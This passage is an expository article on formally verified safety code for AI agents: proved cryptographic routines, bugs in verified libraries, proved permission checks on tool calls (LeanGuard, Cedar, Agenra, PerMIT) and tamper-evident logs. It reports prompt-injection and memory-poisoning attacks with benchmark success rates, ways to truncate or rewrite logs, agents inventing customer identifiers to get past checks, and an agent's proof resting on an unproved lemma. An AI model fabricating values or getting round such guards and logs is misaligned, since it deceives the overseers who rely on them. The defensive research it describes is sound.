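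Compilers usually put constant tables in read-only memory, where this write would crash the program. A permission check is more exposed, because its counters change with every call and its policy changes whenever the company adds a supplier. The damage can also go beyond wrong answers. *Sound Modular Verification of C Code Executing in an Unverified Context* (Agten, Jacobs and Piessens, 2015) points out that a memory error in an unverified module can lead to invalid memory accesses inside the verified one, which can then lose all its guarantees, including memory safety.

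Suppose the invoice company proves its permission check correct and links it into the agent runtime, the program that carries out the model's tool calls. The check has 300 lines. The proof doesn't cover the runtime's other 300,000 lines, which handle network traffic, parse the model's output and unpack PDF files. If the PDF code has a memory bug, an attacker might use a crafted invoice to add a stranger to the list of known suppliers, or to change "deny" to "allow" just after the check returns it. Proving the check correct therefore does little by itself to guarantee that the runtime enforces the policy.

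The company could rewrite the rest of the runtime in a memory-safe language, but it would still have to trust that language's own runtime and any unsafe code. It could also run the check as a separate process, so that the processor and the operating system keep other code out of the check's memory. The operating system would then be part of the trusted base.

Agten and colleagues add protection inside a single program. According to *SecRef* (2025), their compiler inserts runtime checks at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and verified code keeps some of its memory entirely private. Unverified C code can write anywhere in the rest, so before calling it, the program hashes all the shared memory that the call must not change. The program hashes that memory again after the call, and a different result reveals an illegal write. Hashing that much memory around every call could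 be slow.

Researchers have also built SECOMP, a compiler based on CompCert for a version of C with compartments, and proved that the compartments remain secure after compilation. But the proof uses a simplified model of memory, according to *Blame-aware Recomposition for Secure Compilation Proofs of Low-Level Compartment Isolation* (2026). The model can't represent a heap overflow, one of the most common ways for code to damage a neighbouring compartment, and it assumes that no program can read or modify code in memory.

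### From C code to a security property

Verified code can also have verified neighbours, and then the proofs can support each other. HMAC is a method for authenticating messages, including log records, that uses a hash function such as SHA-256. The sender and the receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a tag from the key and the message, and the receiver computes it again and compares the two. Beringer and colleagues proved three things about HMAC in Rocq or took them from earlier proofs:

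1. OpenSSL's C code computes the function that the HMAC standard defines.
2. That function is pseudorandom, meaning that an attacker without the key has almost no chance of telling its tags from random ones.
3. The assembly code that CompCert produces behaves like the C code.

Together, these proofs show that the assembly code computes a pseudorandom function. This follows only if each proof's result exactly matches the next proof's starting point. The first two did not match, because the standard describes HMAC on bytes, while cryptographers analyse it on strings of bits. If the two descriptions had defined slightly different functions, each proof would still have been correct, but the conclusion could have been false.

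Beringer and colleagues proved the two descriptions equivalent, which meant working through some nontrivial details. For example, the original security paper covered padding in one sentence, but the security argument needs different messages to stay different after SHA-256 pads them to a full block. A straightforward conversion from bits to bytes breaks this property, so the theorem has to exclude messages that aren't a whole number of bytes long.

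The second step also rests on assumptions about SHA-256. An attacker's advantage is the difference between the probability of answering "this is HMAC" when it is HMAC and when it is a random function. The proof gives the bound

advantage against HMAC ≤ A₁ + A₂ + A₃.

A₁ is an attacker's advantage in telling SHA-256's inner compression function from a random function. A₂ is the attacker's probability of finding two messages with the same hash when a secret key replaces SHA-256's usual starting value. A₃ is like A₁, except that the key and message swap roles and the attacker can flip chosen bits of the unknown key. Nobody knows how to prove that any of the three is small, but cryptographers assume all three are because years of attempts to break SHA-256 have failed.

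Some cryptographers, including Daniel Bernstein, also argue that this kind of theorem has little practical value because it doesn't properly account for attackers who do a lot of computation in advance. Beringer and colleagues concede that this may well be true. If someone finds a better definition of security, only the security proof has to change, not the proof about the C code.

Ye and colleagues extended the chain to a random number generator. Tests are nearly useless for this kind of code, since it is possible to build a generator with a secret backdoor whose output passes every statistical test. HMAC-DRBG keeps a secret key k and a block v. To produce output, it repeatedly replaces v with HMAC(k, v) and returns each new v. After every request it also replaces k. The proof bounds an attacker's advantage by

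calls · (advantage against HMAC + (1 + b)² / 2^η),

where b is the number of blocks per call and η is the number of bits in a block. The last term covers the chance that a block repeats, after which the output would go round in a loop. For 2^48 calls and an attacker with a million processors running for a year, Ye and colleagues estimate an advantage of about 2^−52, provided that nobody knows a much better attack on SHA-256 than brute force.

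The theorem assumes that k and v start out perfectly random. The standard derives them by passing the random seed to HMAC as a message, with a fixed key. Existing proofs that HMAC can extract randomness from such a seed require a random key, so they may not apply here. Ye and colleagues proved that the C code follows the standard in this step, but not that the step is secure. This gap is significant because several of the real failures they list came from bad seeding.

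The proof is also about code that combines the generator from mbedTLS with the verified HMAC from a 1999 version of OpenSSL.

| Lines of Rocq | C code meets specification | Specification is secure | Linking the two descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | 6,539 | no known proof | |
| HMAC | 2,832 | 472 | 4,010 |
| HMAC-DRBG | about 10,200 | about 4,500 | about 700 (part of the 10,200) |

The C code is short by comparison: 235 lines for SHA-256 and 134 for HMAC. Linking the two descriptions of HMAC took more lines than the other two columns combined. The generator took about seven person-months: five for the security proof, one for the C code, done by someone new to Verifiable C, and one for connecting everything.

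Chaining proofs also shrinks the trusted base. Appel's specification of SHA-256 has 416 lines, more than the program itself, but 247 of them describe how the C functions behave when other code calls them. Once the HMAC proof relies on this description, Rocq checks both that the functions satisfy it and that it is enough for the HMAC proof, so nobody has to trust it any more. Likewise, nobody has to trust the definition of HMAC once the generator's proof relies on it. If someone had copied that definition incorrectly from the standard, the generator would still be secure under the stated assumptions, although it might not be compatible with other software.

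### Failures around verified code

The two flaws mentioned earlier in lean-zip, the Lean compression library, were more dangerous together than apart. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that decompressing the compressor's output returns the original data, for any data under 1 GB. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent that attacked the library with 105 million automatically generated inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which reserves n + 24 bytes when a program requests an array of n bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. A 64-bit sum wraps around to zero at 2^64, so a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes reserves only 23. The program then writes the incoming data past the end of the reserved space.

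The trusted base failed here, but only because the unproved archive reader supplied an unchecked size as n. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger the overflow. The compression theorem was still true, but it didn't apply because a malicious archive is not the output of the compressor.

Cryptographic libraries have a longer record. HACL\*, whose verified code is used in Firefox and Linux, has about 135,000 lines of generated code and another 1,800 lines of unproved C that connect it to different platforms. Bhargavan writes that in nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in specifications, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 unproved lines.

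Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops libcrux, a partly verified Rust library that includes the new encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Its unproved code has had several serious bugs:

- On some Arm processors, a substitute for a missing processor instruction passed on the wrong arguments. This corrupted hashes and led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025). The trusted base failed.
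- Also on Arm, constant-time operations for swapping and selecting values could return wrong results. RustSec's *Potentially Incorrect Output of Constant-Time Swap/Select on Aarch64* (2026) rates the severity at 8.2 out of 10. The fix changed a comparison at the level of processor instructions, which proofs about Rust code normally have to take on trust.
- The code for checking ML-DSA signatures accepted some that the standard requires it to reject, as GitLab Advisory Database's *libcrux-ml-dsa* reports. This code had no proof. It is the closest of these cases to a permission check that allows a forbidden call.

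Bhargavan wrote on 12 February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports three in response. Two are errors in the specification of ML-KEM. The first is in rounding. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 before it divides. Compression in ML-KEM divides by 3329, so it adds 1664. Decompression divides by 2^d, where d is the number of bits in the compressed value, so it should add 2^(d−1), but the specification adds 1664 there too. With d = 1, it therefore turns 0 into 832 instead of 0. (Symbolic Software writes that the specification is wrong for every input, which is true for d up to 10, but for d = 11 it is right for 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs.) The second error is that the specification of encryption omits a step that converts a polynomial back from a transformed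 representation.

In the first two bugs, the specification was wrong and the Rust code was right. A finished proof would have exposed the mismatch, but the developers had told the prover to accept the relevant modules without checking them. The third bug is a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. It survived because the default settings skip slow proofs, so nobody had run this one.

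Bhargavan's statement is defensible if "verified code" means the Rust code, since none of the three bugs affected what that code computes. The project's documentation is harder to defend, because it listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified. Bhargavan also writes that every change has to pass verification again, but Symbolic Software found no automated run with the slow proofs switched on. The two companies are in an open dispute, but the wrong constant is easy to check by hand.

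*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), also from Symbolic Software, gives a wider count of thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. The same kinds of failure occurred in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects documented and managed them very differently. The program that translates Rust into the prover's language can also introduce errors. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports several kinds of difference between the Rust code and what the prover receives.

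AI-written proofs can have the same kind of hole. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examines an AI agent's attempt to use Verifiable C to prove that a C library for SHA-256 is memory-safe. The agent wrote specifications for all 25 functions and proofs for 11. The proofs relied on a lemma in the installed copy of Verifiable C that ended with `Admitted`, the Rocq command for accepting a lemma without proof. The agent's own files never used the command, and Rocq accepted all of them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) guards against such problems with eight checks, including ones for removed proof obligations and edits to protected files.

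### What carries over to safety code

Someone verifying a permission check can use the same tools and bottom-up method, along with existing lemmas about machine arithmetic, arrays and lists. Such reuse already works within cryptography, where the Rust project that found the SHAKE bug applied its proof patterns for one family of hash functions to another. A proved routine can also go into new software unchanged. For example, a log could use the verified HMAC, whose theorem guarantees that the tags are correct but not that the log contains every tool call.

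The permission check needs its own theorem, and the specification will be harder to get right. The standard for SHA-256 is a public document with about 16 relevant pages, which Appel turned into 169 lines of Rocq. Many people have implemented the standard independently, and anyone can compare results. Ye and colleagues' specification of the random number generator passed all 240 official test cases they ran it on. A company's rule that mail may go only to known suppliers has no official test cases. Somebody has to decide whether the rule allows mail to a supplier's new address, a subsidiary, or a second recipient in copy, and the answers may change next month. If experts can copy a wrong constant into the specification of a published standard, similar mistakes in a private policy are likely, and fewer people will be looking for them.

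The other difference is input and output. SHA-256 reads its input from memory and writes its result there, and the proof assumes that nothing else changes that memory while it runs. A permission check may have to read a policy file, receive calls over a network connection and write to a log. The file can change after the check reads it but before the mail goes out, and the disk can be full. The specification therefore has to describe what the operating system might do at each step, and this description becomes part of the trusted base.

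The random number generator's proof contains a small version of this. It treats the system's source of randomness as a stream of bytes, and the theorem states what the code returns for a given stream. OSS-Verify goes further and covers every response in its model of the operating system, but so far only for single-threaded programs, whereas an agent runtime usually handles many calls at once.

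## Permission checks on tool calls

The verified permission checks that researchers have built for AI agents split the work in two. Unproved code first collects all the data the decision depends on, and a proved function with no access to files or networks then uses that data to allow or deny the call. The collecting code becomes part of the trusted base, but the theorem can leave out most of the operating system's behaviour because the specification only has to describe a decision about data already collected.

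*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a check of this kind, written in Lean. LeanGuard handles each tool call in five steps:

1. The host program catches the call before it reaches the tool and treats everything in it as untrusted data.
2. An adapter, written for the particular application, takes a snapshot of the real database and derives the facts that the rules need, such as who owns an order. Text in tool outputs never counts as evidence, so a sentence in an invoice about the manager's approval changes nothing.
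3. The proved function evaluates the policy's rules on these facts and on the history of earlier calls.
4. If a relevant rule runs into an error, such as a missing database field, the function denies the call.
5. If the function allows the call, LeanGuard records the attempt, runs the tool, and then records the outcome as success, failure or unknown.

The order in the last step matters. Suppose the agent may pay each invoice once, and the connection to the bank drops before the bank replies. If the check recorded only successful payments, a retry would look like a first attempt and the company might pay twice. LeanGuard has already recorded the attempt, so it refuses the retry, but somebody has to sort the matter out by hand if the first payment never went through.

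Some calls also need a person's approval. Each approval works once, and only for the exact call and version of the data that the person saw, so the agent can't get approval for a €50 payment and use it for a €5,000 one. The proof covers these checks, but not the step that turns a customer's "yes, go ahead" into an approval record.

### When a check needs separation logic

LeanGuard's decision procedure is a pure function, so it returns a value without modifying anything. Aliasing, where two names refer to the same list, is harmless because no code can modify the list. The proofs don't have to show that the rest of memory stays unchanged, so ordinary logic with induction over lists is enough. The proofs for the other verified agent checks described below are also about pure functions in Lean, and none of them needs separation logic.

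The pointers haven't disappeared, though. They are in the machine code that Lean's compiler produces and in Lean's runtime, both of which the theorems take on trust. Separation logic becomes necessary when someone wants a proof about code that handles memory itself:

- A check in C keeps its policy and counters in memory cells that other pointers might reach. Rust's compiler already rules out most of this aliasing, but not in code marked `unsafe`.
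- If the runtime can add a supplier to the list while the check is reading it, the proof has to establish who may touch the list at each moment.
- With threads, two correct decisions can add up to a wrong one. If the agent has one email left and two calls arrive together, both threads may read the counter as 1 and both may answer allow.

Concurrent separation logic, which extends the logic to threads, handles the last case by giving ownership of the counter to a lock. Only the thread that holds the lock has the assertion p ↦ n, so only that thread can read or change the counter. Processing one call at a time is simpler, but then the code that enforces this has to be correct.

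### LeanGuard's admission rule

A LeanGuard policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit places a call in an authorised class, a requirement adds a condition that must also hold, and a forbid blocks the call outright. Let c stand for the proposed call together with the facts and the history. Among the rules that apply to c, LeanGuard decides as follows:

D(c) = allow ⇔ (p(c) for some permit p) ∧ (r(c) for every requirement r) ∧ (¬f(c) for every forbid f) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

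The invoice company might permit its agent to use the mail tool, require the recipient to be a known supplier, and forbid the agent to attach contracts. A call that no permit covers fails by default, and a broad permit can't override an unmet requirement or a prohibition.

ErrorFree closes a common security hole. Suppose the file store has no type on record for one of the contracts. A carelessly written program would treat "this file is a contract" as false, skip the forbid, and send the file. LeanGuard treats "false" and "could not evaluate" as different results and denies the call in the second case, which engineers call a fail-closed check.

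Many sensible rules are about what happened earlier, so LeanGuard has three operators for the past:

- PREVIOUS: a property held at the last relevant event.
- ONCE: a matching event happened at some earlier time. For example, the agent has read the invoice it wants to pay.
- SINCE: a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. For example, nobody has changed the supplier's address since a person confirmed it.

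A rule can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events that involve the same person, conversation or resource. For example, a rule can refer to the previous event for a particular order, even if the agent has done other things since.

The program that evaluates these rules can't serve as its own specification, so Sankar and colleagues also define each rule's meaning independently in LeanLTL, a Lean library for linear temporal logic, a logic for describing sequences of states. The library's operators describe future states, so LeanGuard orders the history from newest to oldest. "Once in the past" then becomes "eventually", and "since" becomes "until". Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the rule holds under the independent definition, and they extend the result to the whole admission rule. Lean checks the proofs when the company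 builds the policy, so they don't delay tool calls. A script also rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, Lean's counterpart of the `Admitted` command that left a gap in the AI-written SHA-256 proofs.

The soundness theorem guarantees that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the admission rule under the independent definition. The agent therefore cannot cause any change that the policy denies, provided that the adapter's facts match the real state of the system and every consequential call goes through the check (complete mediation). For example, if the adapter reads yesterday's copy of the supplier list, the agent can send mail to a supplier the company dropped this morning, even though the theorem still holds.

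The theorem is also true of a check that denies everything, so only tests can show how useful LeanGuard is.

### What enforcement cost in tests

Sankar and colleagues first used τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with simulated customers and written company policies. A language model drafted Lean rules from the policies for retail, airline and telecom tasks, and people corrected them. The corrected set had 45 rules for 43 tools, in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks.

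Without a guard, the agents made at least 33 data-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 attempts. Seventeen of these calls broke a rule that depends on earlier events, such as the requirement to identify the customer first. With LeanGuard there were necessarily no such calls, because it runs only the calls it admits. This result confirms that the parts work together, but it doesn't measure LeanGuard's effect.

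Agents completed 72.7% of the tasks without a guard and 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused forbidden calls. When its refusals also included the broken rule and a hint, agents completed 70.9%, and this drop from the unguarded rate could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The whole drop came from retail tasks, where completion fell by 7.9 percentage points. Completion of airline and telecom tasks rose slightly.

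The Lean rules also don't capture everything in the written policies. A language model that judged the agents' actions against the full policy text found violations in 9.7% of the unguarded attempts and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and hints. Some of these findings were the judge's mistakes, but others were real violations that no Lean rule prohibited, such as passing a customer to human staff too early.

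The second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection. Direct attacks put the malicious request in the agent's instructions, and indirect ones hide it in data the agent reads.

| Share that succeeded on DTap | No guard | LeanGuard with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Legitimate tasks, telecom only | 75.1% | 75.3% |

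Agents completed far fewer legitimate tasks under LeanGuard because the test policy let them read the customer's records and public data but not write anything. Of the 1,918 legitimate cases that an agent solved only without the guard, 992 were medical cases in which LeanGuard blocked the patient's registration, and another 810 needed some other unauthorised write. The same policy accounts for much of the protection against attacks. In the finance and legal tests, no attacks or legitimate tasks succeeded under LeanGuard.

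Telecom is the fairest test because its legitimate tasks rarely require writes. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing the amount of work completed. Nobody has yet measured how much protection remains under a policy that allows the writes that ordinary work requires.

In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover. Examples include a wrong bill amount and a manipulated diagnosis.

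### Why LeanGuard refused shell commands

For DTap, each tool has a contract that maps a call's arguments to its effects, such as reading a certain record or placing a certain trade. The rules then determine whether the agent may cause those effects. LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine their effects, and 2,728 of them were general shell commands.

The effect of a command such as `python tidy.py` depends on what is in the file, which the agent may have written a minute ago, and on every program that the file starts. No method can determine what an arbitrary program will do without running it. A check that requires the effects in advance must therefore either rely on a guess or block the command, and a fail-closed check blocks it. The same problem came up in finance, where LeanGuard blocked 835 orders to buy or sell at the market price because it couldn't compare an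 unknown price with a budget.

One remedy is to offer narrower tools. For example, LeanGuard could handle restricted forms of `sed` and `find`, the standard commands for editing and finding files. The other is to run commands in a sandbox that limits the damage they can do.

### Cedar, a policy language in commercial use

LeanGuard is a research system, but Amazon sells a permission check with related proofs. The check uses Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access policies. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a Cedar policy as a finite set of permit and forbid rules, each specifying who may or may not do what to which resource, with optional `when` and `unless` conditions. Companies have been able to apply such rules to agents' tool calls through Amazon's AgentCore Gateway since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gateway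 checks only the calls that pass through it.

The invoice company's mail policy might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_mail", resource)
when { context.recipientIsSupplier };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_mail", resource)
when { context.attachmentKind == "contract" };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy is satisfied and no forbid policy is. The Lean model of this decision is a short function, and AWS has proved in Lean that it returns deny whenever a forbid policy is satisfied.

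Unlike LeanGuard, Cedar ignores a rule that fails with an error, as Cedar's security documentation explains. Suppose again that a contract has no type on record. The second rule fails because `attachmentKind` doesn't exist, so Cedar skips it. The first rule then permits the mail, and the contract goes out. The theorem is still true, because the forbid rule was never satisfied.

Cedar's main protection against this is a validator, which checks policies against a declaration of what data each request contains. Its algorithm also has a proof in Lean. If the declaration lists `attachmentKind` as optional, the validator requires the rule to test first whether the field exists. But the obvious fix, "the field exists and equals contract", is false for a file without a type, so the contract is still sent. The company would have to forbid the email unless the field exists and has a value other than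 contract.

Cedar's proofs also cover a Lean model rather than the engine that makes the decisions. Amazon wrote the engine in Rust and compares it with the model on large numbers of random inputs, a method called differential testing. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Amazon didn't deploy the Lean code itself because few programmers know Lean, the language lacks useful libraries, and its compiler produces C, where a compiler bug could become a memory error. The flaw in Lean's runtime that the compression library exposed shows that this last worry was reasonable. LeanGuard runs the Lean functions it has proofs about, so it depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, while Cedar depends on the random tests to catch every important difference between the engine and the model.

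Several proof checkers accept the proofs about the model. Lean's *Test "cedar"* exports the Lean development as a file of 15.9 million lines, and the fastest of them checks it in about ten seconds.

According to *Cedar* (2024), Cedar's design also lets a tool translate policies exactly into logic and check that a rewritten set grants the same permissions as the old one. The tool compares the two sets one request at a time, which is no longer enough once permissions can run out.

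### Permissions that run out

Suppose an agent may delete two files, A and B, once each. Its permissions form an ordered list, and each call uses up the first one that fits:

1. One deletion of B.
2. One deletion of A.

An administrator now makes the first permission more generous, so that it covers one deletion of A or B. This example comes from *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), which presents a policy language and a Lean check for permissions of this kind. The change has two surprising effects:

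| Deletions, in order | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
| A, then B | both allowed | A allowed, B refused |
| A, then A | second one refused | both allowed |

In the second row, deleting A now uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. Widening the permission has broken a legitimate workflow and allowed a forbidden one. Comparing single requests wouldn't reveal the breakage, because every deletion that was possible before is still possible on its own. A test that deleted B first wouldn't reveal it either.

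No method of choosing which permission to use up can solve the problem in general. For example, an agent might have one permission to delete A or B and another to delete A or C, each good for one use. If the agent deletes A first, the check must use up one of the permissions before the next request arrives. Using up the first makes a later deletion of B fail, and using up the second makes a later deletion of C fail.

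Agenra keeps the simple first-fit rule and instead proves that particular changes are harmless. It does this with a simulation between the old and new ledgers, where a ledger lists the permissions and how often each has been used. The proof needs a relation between the two ledgers that holds at the start. When the relation holds and the old ledger allows a call, the new one must allow it too, and the relation must still hold afterwards. By induction, the new policy then admits every sequence of calls that the old one admitted.

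For a change that only raises limits, the relation is that each permission has at least as many uses left in the new ledger as in the old. Suppose the old ledger pays for a call with permission j and the new one with permission k. There are two cases:

- If k = j, both lose one use and the relation still holds.
- Otherwise k comes before j, because permission j still has uses left in the new ledger too, and first-fit stops at the first permission that can pay. Permission k must already be used up in the old ledger, or the old ledger would have chosen it as well. The new ledger has at least 0 uses of k left after paying, which is enough.

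The widened permission fails this test. After the deletion of A, the old ledger has one use of permission 1 left and none of permission 2. The new ledger has no uses of permission 1 left and one of permission 2, so only the old ledger allows B.

Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tried the method on 51 changes to small policies. A separate program explored every sequence of calls and found that 21 changes preserved all workflows and 30 broke at least one. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. The researchers wrote these changes themselves, so the perfect score doesn't predict how often the method will succeed on real ones. They also tested one change from a real project, an open-source app builder that raised its quota of free messages from five to ten. Agenra certified it, but the encoding was not exact, since the real app returns a message to the quota when sending fails and Agenra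 doesn't.

A certified change can still be unsafe. In another test, an agent had to send the public part of a confidential report to one person, once. Raising the limit from one email to two preserves every workflow, so Agenra certifies it, and the agent can now send the report twice.

Agenra's theorems leave a good deal to trust:

- A Python layer translates the policy, passes each call to the Lean code and runs the tool. It has to run exactly the call that Lean checked. The boundary between the agent and this layer doesn't hold against arbitrary Python code in the same process.
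- Lean's compiler and runtime have to work correctly.
- The application must describe correctly what each tool does and which data is confidential. In one test, a tool for deleting several files declared fewer deletions than it carried out, and an undeclared deletion went through.
- The people and scanners that approve calls or classify data must judge correctly.
- Calls must run one at a time. A lock enforces this, and the proofs don't cover overlapping calls.

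In trials with live agents, fixed attacks got an unguarded Qwen model to send the raw report in 15 of 20 attempts. With Agenra, none of the attempts succeeded, but a guard that the researchers had written by hand, without proofs, also stopped them all. Agenra's policy at the time accepted any public text as the body of the email, not just the public part of the report. It would have allowed five calls recorded in the trials that the handwritten guard would have refused. A later rule closed this gap.

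### Values that come back from memory

Agenra follows data within one task, but many agents also keep notes between sessions. Suppose an attacker puts a false email address for a supplier in an invoice, and the agent saves it. Three weeks later, in a different session, the agent looks up the supplier's address and sends a payment query to the attacker, using a call that looks normal.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects such a memory by keeping its untrusted contents away from the model that makes decisions. All tool output goes into an untrusted store. A second model, which has no tools, can search this store, but the deciding model receives only an opaque reference, something like "item 7". When the deciding model tries to send an email to item 7, a confirmation gate displays the exact address, where it came from and which tool will use it. A person or another model then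 accepts or rejects the address.

Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design. The first, Action Integrity, covers every argument that reaches a sensitive tool. Either the user typed exactly that value, or the user accepted exactly that value for that tool. The second, Reasoning Integrity, compares two runs with the same user input, random choices and schedule but different untrusted memories. Let DT be the complete record of what the gate displayed and what the answers were, and let Beh be everything the deciding model did. Then

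DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⇒ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2).

This is a form of noninterference. Text in the untrusted store can affect the agent's behaviour only by changing what appears at the gate or how someone answers there.

Action Integrity assumes that whoever accepts a value intends its use, and a language model making that decision may not judge this well. An acceptance also remains in force, and it covers one value for one tool, not a combination of values. If the user accepts an address for the mail tool one day and a contract as an attachment on another, the agent can email the contract to that address without anyone having approved that email.

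Lean has checked both theorems for a single user's memory. The proofs for memory shared by many users were done by hand and have not been machine-checked, and no proof connects the Lean model to the running software.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT with four models on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of attacks that stay dormant in memory until a later session. Without a defence, attack success rates ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the model and the type of memory. With PerMIT and a language model as the gate, no attack succeeded. When the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, so much of the protection in these tests didn't depend on the gate's decisions. The loss of usefulness depended on what did the checking. For Kimi-K2.5, the average score on legitimate memory tasks was 91 with a perfect judge, 91 when the model did its own checking and 71 with a small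 Qwen model.

### Blocked calls and finished tasks

When a permission check blocks a call, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents rarely manage this. It tested two models, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, on airline and retail tasks from an earlier version of τ²-bench. Each model acted as the agent and also checked its own proposed calls, sending rejected ones back for revision. In one setting the check caught 94% of the forbidden calls, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules.

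Without any check, the same models completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks within the rules. The check mostly failed to improve a result that was already near zero, so these numbers don't show that checks ruin agents' performance. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the data. In that setting, agents completed 21.5% of the tasks with the check on, and an audit found that nearly all of these successes broke a rule, so the check probably missed many of the violations the audit counted.

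In the most common violation, the agent invented an identifier. When one customer hesitated to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system accepted it. A language model that reads the conversation can easily miss this. Sah and colleagues recommend a check that tracks which values came from the customer or the database, which would catch the invented ones.

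*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the finding its lowest grade for certainty because it rests on a single study that nobody has repeated. By contrast, LeanGuard's results on τ²-bench show that agents can still finish most of their tasks under a strict check. With hints, its agents finished 70.9% of their tasks, and no call in any of them broke a Lean rule. LeanGuard and that single study used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other.

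They do agree that agents seldom recover from a refusal. With LeanGuard's hints, the agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action in only 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. However, 344 of the 1,613 calls that the policy denied should not have ended in a recovery. These calls had no acceptable version, because the agent had already done the job or the policy ruled it out altogether.

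Another 252 calls failed only because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of these, a search program in Lean found a corrected call and proved that the policy allows it, typically in 2 milliseconds. The search ran only after the experiments, so no agent has yet received such a correction.

A company can also check in advance whether a policy leaves any way to do the work. Agenra includes a search that goes through all sequences of calls up to a chosen length, looking for both forbidden and useful outcomes. If it finds neither, it reports the policy as vacuous instead of safe. For the task with the confidential report, it reported the policy as vacuous up to five steps, because the shortest successful delivery takes six. The search took 0.8 seconds for six steps and 154 seconds for eight.

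## Logs and monitors

LeanGuard and Agenra base their decisions partly on earlier calls, so errors in the record of those calls can lead to wrong decisions. People also need that record after an incident, which is when an attacker has the most reason to change it. A log is tamper-evident if a reader can detect such changes. A proved cryptographic routine helps the log more directly than it helps any other part of the safety code.

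### A chain of three entries

Suppose the log writer holds a secret key k and uses the verified HMAC to compute a tag for every entry:

tag_i = HMAC(k, tag_(i−1) || entry_i)

The sign || joins two strings of bytes, and tag_0 is a fixed starting value. The invoice company's log has three entries:

1. Read invoice 118.
2. Mail a contract to a stranger.
3. Pay invoice 118.

An auditor who also has k recomputes the tags and compares them with the stored ones. An attacker who wants to hide the second entry has several options:

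- **Change entry 2 without knowing k.** The auditor's result for the new text doesn't match tag_2. The attacker would have to guess the right tag, which is practically impossible if HMAC is pseudorandom. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also fails, because each tag depends on the one before.
- **Cut off the end.** If the attacker removes entry 3 and its tag, the rest is exactly the log that the writer had after two entries. Every tag is right, so the auditor notices nothing. Removing entries 2 and 3 together works just as well.
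- **Steal k.** The attacker rewrites entry 2, recomputes tag_2 and tag_3, and again every tag is right.

The HMAC code works perfectly in all of these cases. Let W be the list of entries that the writer appended and L the list that the auditor receives. Leaving aside lucky guesses, the most that a theorem about this log can state is:

the auditor accepts L ⇒ L is a beginning of W, or the attacker has k.

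*Cryptis* (Azevedo de Amorim, Ahmed and Gaboardi, 2025) proves specifications of this kind in Rocq. It extends Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, with a rule for protected messages: when a program receives one, either the message satisfies an agreed condition or the key has leaked. The logic treats secrecy as a resource, like a memory cell, so a proof can track what remains true after a key leaks. The proofs assume idealised cryptography, in which nobody can guess a key and encryption is a perfect black box. The paper applies the logic to login protocols and a small database server, and an audit log would be a natural next case.

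### Keys that change after every entry

The usual defence against a stolen key is to replace it after each entry with k_(i+1) = F(k_i), where F is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and to erase the old key. Someone who breaks in after entry 3 finds only k_4. The auditor keeps k_1 safe and can compute every later key from it.

This changes the log writer's specification. The precondition has key ↦ k, and the postcondition must have key ↦ F(k), which forces the code to overwrite the old key in that cell. It doesn't force the code to overwrite copies the compiler left in registers or on the stack. An attacker who found a leftover copy of k_1 could compute every later key, which would defeat the scheme.

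Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found two attacks on the best-known design of this kind, by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. That design links the entries with a plain hash chain, which needs no key, and then puts a keyed tag on each link. A reader checks the hashes and sends only the last link and its tag to a trusted server. Suppose an attacker breaks in after entry 3:

1. The attacker changes entry 2 and recomputes the hashes for entries 2 and 3, leaving their old tags in place.
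2. The attacker writes a fourth entry and uses the stolen k_4 to give it a valid tag.
3. The reader finds that all the hashes fit, and the server confirms the last tag.

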